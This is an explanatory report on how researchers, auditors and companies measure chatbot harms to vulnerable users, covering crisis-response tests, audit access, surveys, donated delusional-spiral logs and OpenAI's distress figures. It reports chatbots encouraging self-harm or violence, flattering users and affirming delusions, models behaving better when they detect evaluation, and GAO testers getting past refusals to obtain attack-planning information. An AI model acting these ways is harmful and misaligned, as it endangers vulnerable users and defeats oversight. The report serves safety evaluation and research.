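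*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, found that general-purpose assistants responded appropriately to a simulated teenager in crisis much more often than companion chatbots did. One investigator posed as a teenager in 75 conversations with 25 heavily used chatbots, describing suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or drug use. Two pediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations, and companion chatbots in 10 of 45. The assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 22 conversations, and the companions did so in 5. Because the study included only three conversations per chatbot, it is much better evidence about the two types than about any single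 product.

On the public websites, Cantor and colleagues got direct answers to 4.6% of the questions in the most dangerous category and 48.4% in the next most dangerous. The websites' overall rate of direct answers, 62.2%, includes questions that should get one, such as what to do about a suicidal friend, so it is not a failure rate.

Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots through developer interfaces and report a failure rate of 43.3%. The rate fell to 24.9% when they added a hidden instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. With the instruction, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without it.

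Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario, so the 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. If a chatbot failed each of nine versions independently 6% of the time, it would fail 43% of scenarios under this rule. The real versions share much of their text, so their failures are not independent, but the rule still raises the figure. Without the instruction, the failure rate was 19.9% in conversations where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% in those where the teenager declined it.

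The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan an attack. The requests triggered safeguards such as refusals and account suspensions, but the testers got around them with common techniques. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. GAO tested whether the safeguards could be beaten at all, so its result doesn't measure how often they fail.

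### What a clean result means

A single bad reply proves that a failure is possible. A run of good replies only limits how common failures can be. Suppose the true failure rate is f. The chance that n independent queries all come back clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small f, the solution is close to

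f = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean queries (n) | Failure rate still possible | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A chatbot that gives no bad replies to 3,000 test queries has done well, but it could still have a failure rate of 0.1%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 12 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025. At that failure rate, those conversations would include 12,000 bad replies.

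The bound also applies only to the kind of query tested. In the study by Cantor and colleagues, Claude's website did not directly answer any of the six most dangerous questions in 600 attempts. That puts the average rate of direct answers for those six questions below about 0.5%, and the rate for each one below about 3%. But the same website directly answered a how-to question, which the clinicians had rated two levels less dangerous, 62 times out of 100. Asking the six questions more times would have lowered these bounds but not revealed this.

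Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Scoring errors also make test results less reliable. The model that Cantor and colleagues used to sort replies disagreed with the human raters on 11 of 300 (3.7%). With that much error, automated scoring can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from zero.

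### Why a failure rate is not prevalence

If real conversations fall into several kinds, the overall rate of bad replies is

h = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where f₁ is the failure rate for the first kind, w₁ is the share of real conversations that are of that kind, and so on. A test can estimate each f. The weights come from usage records, which the company holds.

The results from ChatGPT's website show how much the weight given to each question matters. The rates of direct answers to the six most dangerous questions were 0%, 0%, 0%, 25%, 6% and 4%, which average 5.8%. If nine in ten real users asked something like the first three questions and the rest asked something like the fourth, the rate would be 2.5%. If those proportions were reversed, it would be 22.5%. The overall rate of 4.6% for the five websites depends just as heavily on one question, which accounts for 125 of the 138 direct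 answers. Without that question, the rate would be 0.5%.

The same goes for the choice of products. Brewster and colleagues rated 46.7% of all replies as appropriate, but 15 of the 25 chatbots they tested were companions, which have far fewer visitors than the general assistants. Weighting the two groups by their median monthly visits would raise the figure to about 82%. That would still be a guess, because visit counts don't show which chatbots teenagers use in a crisis.

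Testers usually pick difficult messages because they want to find failures, and how many they find varies between testers. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) describes studies in which most chatbots gave crisis resources to simulated teenagers. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a fictional 13-year-old got harmful content 44% of the time. Both findings can be correct because the tests used different messages. Conversations donated by users can help testers write more realistic messages.

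### Where tests differ from ordinary use

Many researchers test through the developer interface, which is easy to automate but can be a poor substitute for testing the app. For the most dangerous questions, Cantor and colleagues got direct answers 24.8% of the time through developer interfaces, more than five times the rate on the websites. On one of those questions, Claude and Grok answered directly every time through the interface, but on their websites Claude never did and Grok did 16 times out of 100. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern on the same question, with one direct answer through the interface and 25 on the website. No simple correction can therefore turn interface results into app results. Interface results are still useful for judging products that other companies build on these models, if those companies add no safeguards of their own.

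Outsiders can't easily recreate a company's chatbot app. Cantor and colleagues note that Anthropic and xAI publish the hidden instructions behind their consumer chatbots, while OpenAI and Meta do not. The researchers suggest that companies offer testers a stable copy of the consumer product.

Tests are also short. Cantor and colleagues sent single messages. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covers nine chatbots in conversations of up to ten turns and reports that extending the shorter conversations to ten turns made little difference. But some of the users who died had exchanged thousands of messages. Mock and colleagues found that later turns mattered even within 20 exchanges. Among chatbots without the added safety instruction, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal, and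 failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined outside help.

Many chatbots adapt to what they have stored about a user. Cantor and colleagues turned off memory and personalization where they could, partly to keep one run from affecting the next. This also made the test less like the experience of someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. Testing for personalization requires building up a history first. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, did this when it tested how AI tools answer basic questions about elections. It compared Google's AI search results in private browsing mode with those for accounts with a history of visiting election-skeptical websites.

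Companies also change their products without notice. Cantor and colleagues tested all five chatbots over three days in March 2026, but the study appeared in October, and they warn that the results may already have been out of date. If a website's failure rate changes between two dates, an outsider can't tell whether the company replaced the model, adjusted a filter or changed the hidden instructions. The developer interface helps here because it identifies model versions. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses the same scripted conversations to test 17 chatbots, five of them in two consecutive versions.

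A test can change the behavior it is meant to measure. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite 2025 research finding that language models often recognize when they are being evaluated. A model that is more careful during a test will look safer than it is. Developers who know the test questions can also make a model look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that they can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes it harder for other researchers to check the work.

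### Account bans and lawsuits

Testers also need the company's permission, or at least its tolerance. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A company can enforce its terms by closing a researcher's account or by suing. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account is a serious penalty for a researcher whose other projects depend on it.

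Fear of a ban also affects which tests people run. Longpre et al. draw on their own and colleagues' experience to describe researchers who chose milder topics or showed their findings only to close contacts. Some companies run access programs for researchers, but they choose who takes part, and there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get in.

Companies have a reason for these rules. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will give suicide instructions sends the same messages as a person who wants to follow the instructions, and an automatic filter can't tell the two people apart. Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would protect their accounts from suspension.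 Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

American law partly protects outside researchers. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can still close a researcher's account or file a civil suit. The department's definition also concerns security flaws, and a chatbot's agreeing with a suicidal teenager may not count as one. Longpre and colleagues would extend the definition to any behavior that the company's usage policy normally prohibits. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

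In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to offer AI researchers protections similar to the Justice Department's. The safe harbor is an industry framework, so it helps only researchers testing the products of organizations that adopt it.

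### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that even a tester with full legal protection would see too little. They want auditors to have white-box access to the model's weights and internal computations, and what they call outside-the-box access to documents, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that inside access makes testing more efficient, because an auditor who can see a model's internal computations can calculate which changes to a message push the model toward a failure, instead of guessing. It also helps auditors explain what they observe. Cantor and colleagues could measure the gap between website and interface, but they couldn't tell how much of it came from hidden instructions, filters or other controls. Inside access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, a model might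 flatter its users' politics. If its internal activity carries no trace of whether a user is liberal or conservative, it can't be tailoring its answers to that. This would be much stronger evidence than a set of sample conversations, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyze large models this thoroughly.

Nine of the chatbots Mock and colleagues tested return the text of their reasoning, which gives a partial view of how they reach their replies. Replies failed 66% of the time when this text didn't mention a risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for every step the criterion required, and 14% when it included a plan for all the steps. The chatbots seem to have more trouble planning a response than spotting danger, although the text may leave out part of the process.

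Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more value in outside access. They call it the minimum that an informative audit needs, and argue that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The differences between websites and developer interfaces suggest that this last point holds only if auditors test the product that people actually use. The two positions are compatible, since outside access can be enough for some audits but not others.

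Goyal and colleagues turned this into an experiment. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied three resources: the probe's access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which stands for computing power.

The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. For reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final predictions alone gave an accurate estimate. More data and computing could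 therefore replace access to the internals, which makes sense because a fairness gap is calculated from a model's outputs.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. The auditor submits one input, and the developer returns the model's answer to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction. Performance was measured as the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, and more queries or computing power didn't help. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, so even full access brought the average to only about 0.69.

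The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some probes used no internal layers, only the text of the replies and in some cases a summary of the probabilities the model gave its words. After training on 3,000 transcripts, these probes averaged 0.90 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Probes that also used one internal layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing. Mistral was the only model for which extra data could make up for the missing layers. The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

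These results support Casper and colleagues' case when a company might deceive its auditor, but weaken it when the auditor only wants to measure outputs. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the developer interface did not.

The experiments are simpler than a real audit, however. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the researchers trained the probes on about a thousand other classifiers for which they already knew the right answers. The 0.5 on manipulation follows largely from the design, since a bare yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. A chatbot's written reply reveals much more about its input. An outside tester can also use a defense that the experiment leaves out, by asking the same questions through ordinary-looking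 test accounts and comparing the answers with those the company gave the official auditor. The company can't selectively change the answers it sends to accounts it doesn't recognize.

The rate of bad replies to suicidal users, like the fairness gap, is a property of outputs, so sending many well-chosen queries to the real app may measure it better than inspecting the model's weights. But "data" in these experiments means queries that the auditor sends. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of usage logs, which they list as a resource others could study. An auditor with a complete copy of the model and unlimited queries would still not know how many conversations about suicide take place in a week, or what people write in them.

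## Studying the people who use the systems

Users know what they type into a chatbot, how often they confide in it and what happens to them afterward. Researchers can learn some of this from surveys, donated conversation logs, medical records and complaints. These sources cover many people who never appear in the news, but they leave out others. Researchers also can't easily tell from any of them whether the chatbot caused the harm a user suffered.

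### Surveys

Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. They found that 72% had used a companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Of the 758 who had used one, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did, and 6% felt this way frequently. Among all the teenagers surveyed, about a quarter had felt uncomfortable at least once and about 4% felt this way frequently.

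Unlike incident counts, these figures measure prevalence, because they refer to a defined population. But it isn't clear what they measure the prevalence of. The survey counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions when teenagers used them that way, and Robb and Mann acknowledge that some respondents may have counted homework help. "Uncomfortable" could refer to a clumsy joke or a sexual message.

The sample has weaknesses too. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, got 719 of the answers from a panel recruited from randomly selected households. About 26% of invited households joined the panel, 78% of those stayed, and half of the teenagers who were then asked completed the survey, for an overall response rate of 10.3%. The other 341 answers came from a commercial panel that people opt into. NORC weighted the results to match the population on age, sex, race, region and parents'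 education. Weighting can't correct for traits nobody measured, so if severely depressed teenagers tend to ignore surveys, the results will understate their problems. The published margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, doesn't include this bias.

Small differences in a survey question can greatly change the answer. In a poll for the charity Mental Health UK, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 37% of British adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Another estimate is that 8% of British adults use AI for "emotional purposes" in a given week. Both can be right, since many people try something once. Estimating E, the number of exposures, requires the weekly figure and the number of conversations per person, which people remember poorly.

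Surveys are better at showing trends, provided the question stays the same. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) describes a nationally representative American survey in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, up from 13.1% in a similar earlier survey. The earlier survey did not record whether the advice concerned a diagnosed illness (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025), so it can't show how much of the use was by the patients doctors worry about most.

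Surveys can also reveal why so few harms reach the public record. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Of the 823 who had used chatbots, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, while 53% had not and the rest preferred not to say. These figures come from only about 140 children. Journalists and regulators rarely hear about a child's experience unless an adult does first, so most of these cases are unlikely to reach them. In the survey of people aged 12 to 21, 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had not discussed it with anyone. Parents also underestimate their children's chatbot use. TechCrunch's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* cites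 a Pew survey in which 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), announces the organization's support for legislation to ban AI companions for minors and quotes its chief executive on a generation that is replacing human connection with machines. The survey itself found that 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions. The data are still useful, but readers should take them from the report's tables rather than the press release.

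Ordinary surveys cannot reliably detect rare, severe harms. If one teenager in 10,000 developed delusions after months with a chatbot, a sample of 1,060 would probably include none of them. A teenager who had developed delusions would probably not describe the beliefs that way, and surveys cannot include people who have died.

### Donated conversation logs

To study severe cases, researchers can ask the people involved, or their families, for their chat logs. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow, often with the chatbot's encouragement. The team found participants through an online survey, journalists, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a support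 organization for people harmed by AI.

There were too many messages to read closely, so a language model labeled each one using 28 codes, such as whether the user expressed suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 560 messages. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the researchers themselves. Agreement varied widely between codes and was only 0.08 for the chatbot's claims about abilities it lacks. Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed.

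Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The paper also gives this last figure as 17%, probably a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

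These percentages describe what happened in 19 severe cases and can't be applied to users in general. The participants volunteered because they, or their families, believed a chatbot had harmed them. Moore and colleagues then excluded eight logs that weren't in English and any that showed no signs of delusion, which is why all 19 remaining logs contain delusional thinking.

The study also has no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages, which may have contributed to the delusions. If the chatbots flattered people who stayed well just as often, flattery alone couldn't explain why some people spiraled into delusion. It could still be dangerous for people who are already vulnerable, a possibility Moore and colleagues raise.

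Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues allow that a chatbot's declarations of love may keep people talking, and also that people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic.

Donated logs are most useful for finding out what goes wrong and for designing better tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 test cases from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, covering 12,591 turns of conversation. It presents current chatbots with these histories and compares their behavior with the original chatbot's replies. Current chatbots still showed behaviors characteristic of the spirals. Using real transcripts addresses a weakness of most outside tests, which use short, invented conversations. The failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because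 every history comes from someone who reported a delusional spiral.

### Clinical records and case reports

Medical records include people who would never donate a log or answer a survey. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 notes on 126 patients contained one of these terms. Two researchers read them and judged that for 38 patients the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problems were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

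Neither 38 out of 54,000 (0.07%) nor 38 out of 126 (30%) reliably estimates how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. The first figure is unreliable because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and the notes mention them for only 0.23% of patients. Actual use among the Danish patients was almost certainly many times higher, since their median age was 27 and about a fifth of young Americans sought mental health advice from a chatbot in 2025 alone. The second figure is unreliable because a psychiatrist is much more likely to note that a patient uses ChatGPT if it features in the patient's delusions than if the patient uses it to plan a holiday.

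The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over the period. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. Østergaard also believes the study found only the "tip of the iceberg". That's plausible given how rarely staff asked, but we can't estimate from the data how many cases went unrecorded.

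Aarhus University states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship, but the OECD's automated incident monitor classified the study as an incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening conditions and suicides. Anyone counting incidents in the monitor would count this study as a harm that had occurred.

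Surveys of clinicians have a different problem with denominators. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports on a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 35% of whom had patients who used AI as an auxiliary therapist. The 35% is a share of psychologists, and the share of patients could be far smaller, because a psychologist with 50 patients is counted even if only one of them uses AI this way.

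Case reports give much more detail about individual patients. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of medication, his symptoms had improved little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI system. His delusions began before this increase in use, so the illness may have driven at least some of it, but the chatbot could still have made treatment harder.

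Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. It recommends that clinicians ask patients which models they use, why and how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. That would make later searches of records more informative. South London and Maudsley, a mental health provider in the British National Health Service, describes a project to search its anonymized records for chatbot use. The results will depend on how often its staff have asked about it. Even asking may not be enough, because some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models. The review concludes that the case evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis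 but can't establish that they do.

### Reports from individuals

Patients can also report harm themselves. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts voluntary reports from patients and requires reports from manufacturers and health professionals. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar government system for AI. It would start with mandatory reports of a few severe events and voluntary reports of milder ones, because broad or vague reporting duties could flood the system with poor data. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Their proposed system would differ from an incident database because all the reports would concern one product and come from people with first-hand experience of it.

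For now, users sometimes reveal harms by posting about them on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that the posts exposed the problem because the failure affected almost everyone and the examples were easy to share. A failure that affects only a small group, or that people are ashamed of, is unlikely to go viral.

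Formal reporting systems miss most cases too. The best evidence comes from drug safety. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%, which puts the reporting probability p between 2% and 18%. At those rates, 30 reports could represent anywhere from about 170 to 1,500 reactions. A new system for chatbots would probably do no better, since patients at least know which drug they took and have a doctor who may recognize a side effect.

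#### Finding the groups that are harmed most

Even when p is unknown, reports can show who is harmed most. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks, as each report arrives, whether a group files more reports than expected from its share of users. An ordinary statistical test doesn't work here, because repeating it after every report eventually produces a false alarm by chance.

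One version of the method works like a series of bets. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and its overseers want an alarm if teenagers file more than twice that share of reports, or 20%. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every report. If the report comes from a teenager, the gambler's money grows by 80%, and if it doesn't, it shrinks by 20%. When exactly 20% of reports come from teenagers, the bet is fair:

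0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

If teenagers file fewer than 20% of reports, the gambler loses on average. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, no matter how long the game lasts. Reaching $200 is therefore good evidence that teenagers file more than 20% of reports. If every second report came from a teenager, the money would grow by 44% with each pair of reports and pass $200 after about 30 reports. To monitor 20 groups at once, the overseers could run 20 such games, with at most a 10% chance of any false alarm. The actual method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

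Dai and colleagues tested it on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They checked 29 groups defined by age and sex, and set the alarm threshold for a group's share of reports at twice its share of vaccinated people. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, while doctors in 2021 would have needed earlier case reports to know that.

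The method needs reference data on each group's share of the product's users. For vaccines, the government publishes coverage by age and by sex, and the researchers multiplied the two to estimate the share of vaccinated people who were, say, men aged 18 to 29. For a chatbot, the company has the best figures, although surveys could provide rough ones. Each group's share of users may not be enough. If teenagers are 10% of users but have 20% of the conversations, they could file twice their share of reports even though each conversation is no more dangerous for them than for anyone else.

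Interpreting an alarm also requires an assumption about who reports. If a group's share of users matches its share of exposures, and all reports are true, then the identity R = E × h × p gives

(share of reports) / (share of users) = (h_G / h) × (p_G / p)

where h_G and p_G are the group's own harm rate and reporting probability, and h and p are the averages for all users. Suppose a group files 1.75 times its share of reports. If its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a harm, their harm rate is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they could be twice as likely to report, the alarm doesn't show that they are harmed more at all. The overall level of p cancels out, which is the method's great advantage, but the ratio between groups doesn't.

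Smaller differences take much longer to detect. In a simulation using data on 183,000 mortgage applicants in 115 groups, Dai and colleagues assumed that financially healthy applicants were the most likely to report being denied a loan. The betting version needed 638 reports on average when the alarm was set at 1.2 times a group's share, and more than 16,000 when it was set at 1.8 times. The method also finds only differences between groups, so it would raise no alarm if a chatbot harmed everyone equally.

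### Why it is hard to show cause

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. The same answers also imply that about 29% of lonely children use AI daily, compared with 20% of the others. AI may make children lonely, lonely children may turn to AI for company, or a third factor may explain both. Older children, for example, use AI more and may also be lonelier. Common Sense Media says that a single survey can't distinguish these explanations. It plans to repeat the survey with new groups of children, which will show trends but not whether a particular child's loneliness or AI use came first. To learn that, researchers would have to follow the same children over time.

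The other kinds of evidence have a similar problem. People who donate logs have usually already concluded that the chatbot harmed them. Psychiatric patients were ill, or becoming ill, when a clinician recorded their chatbot use. People who file complaints may be wrong about the cause, and complaints can miss users whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, because those users may not see anything wrong.

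A randomized trial avoids most of this, because chance decides who uses the product. Moore and colleagues cite one in which a chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. Researchers couldn't ethically assign people to a chatbot they expected to encourage delusions, though they could compare an existing chatbot with a safer version. Trials are also too small to detect changes in rare outcomes such as suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. If a product doubled that risk, the expected result of a year-long trial with 100,000 people in each group would be 18 deaths in one group and 9 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

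A user's suicide is, by itself, no evidence against a chatbot. At the same rate, about 90,000 of a billion users with an average risk would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,700 every week, even if the chatbot had no effect. The real number depends on users' ages and countries, but it would be large under any reasonable assumption. Journalists could therefore find a new case every day in which the person had recently used the chatbot.

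Total deaths wouldn't reveal a moderate effect either. If the chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, the rate would move from 9 to 9.09 per 100,000, which is 900 more deaths a year, and a 1% reduction would prevent as many. Nobody could detect either change, because nobody knows precisely enough how many of these users would have died without the chatbot.

Learning that the person had talked to the chatbot about suicide isn't much more informative. People who do so are already at higher risk. The same is presumably true of people who call crisis lines, and nobody treats their deaths as evidence that crisis lines cause suicide. The chatbot's replies are much better evidence. If it discouraged a user from telling a relative, or described the method that the user then chose, the log shows a specific way it could have contributed to the death, although the user might have kept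 silent or found the method elsewhere anyway.

To find out whether such replies raise the risk in general, researchers would need logs from suicidal users who died and from similar users who survived. If 8% of those who died had received an encouraging reply, compared with 2% of the survivors, that would be strong evidence, provided the two groups had been equally ill beforehand. Researchers can't make this comparison from volunteers' logs alone, because they would have to match death records with conversations that the company holds.

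## What companies publish and the inquiries they permit

Companies sometimes publish part of the information they hold, and occasionally they let outsiders investigate. Economists call it selective disclosure when a company decides which facts to publish, when to publish them, and how to measure them. This disclosure has given outsiders figures they could not have worked out themselves, but usually no way to check them.

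### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The most widely used of these figures comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of exposure on the 0.15% figure.

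To produce its figures, OpenAI wrote guides describing signs of distress and the replies it does and doesn't want. It then used a detection system to look for conversations with these signs in real traffic, and graded replies from an updated version of GPT-5 against the guides.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
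| Share of messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in unwanted replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated test, before and after the update | 77%, then 91% | 27%, then 92% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in unwanted replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

The three groups of users overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. A weekly share also can't be converted into a yearly one, because the 1.2 million could be the same people every week or as many as 62 million different people over a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. At the same share, that would be 1.5 million people a week, but the share may have changed.

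Detection errors matter a great deal when the signs being detected are this rare. If OpenAI's system caught 80% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, the 0.15% it flagged would correspond to a true share of only 0.06%. If it missed half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 0.30%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms and that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly. It doesn't give the error rates or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for them.

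OpenAI reported that unwanted replies fell by 65% but did not give the starting rate. The share could have dropped from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. After the fall, a million replies to suicidal users would include 35,000 unwanted ones in the first case and 3,500 in the second. Outsiders therefore got an estimate of exposure (E) but no rate of bad replies in ordinary use. The only failure rate they got was 9%, from an automated test of difficult conversations.

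The tests also do not reliably predict how much ordinary replies improve. Unwanted replies about suicide fell by 61% in the automated test, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real traffic. Unwanted replies about psychosis and mania fell by 89% in the test but by an estimated 65% in real traffic.

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated about 1,800 replies to difficult test conversations, but OpenAI's own systems produced the estimates for real traffic. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the replies were unwanted, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and the agreement corrected for chance would be 0.42 to 0.54. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the clinicians' preference for the new model in all three areas still supports an improvement.

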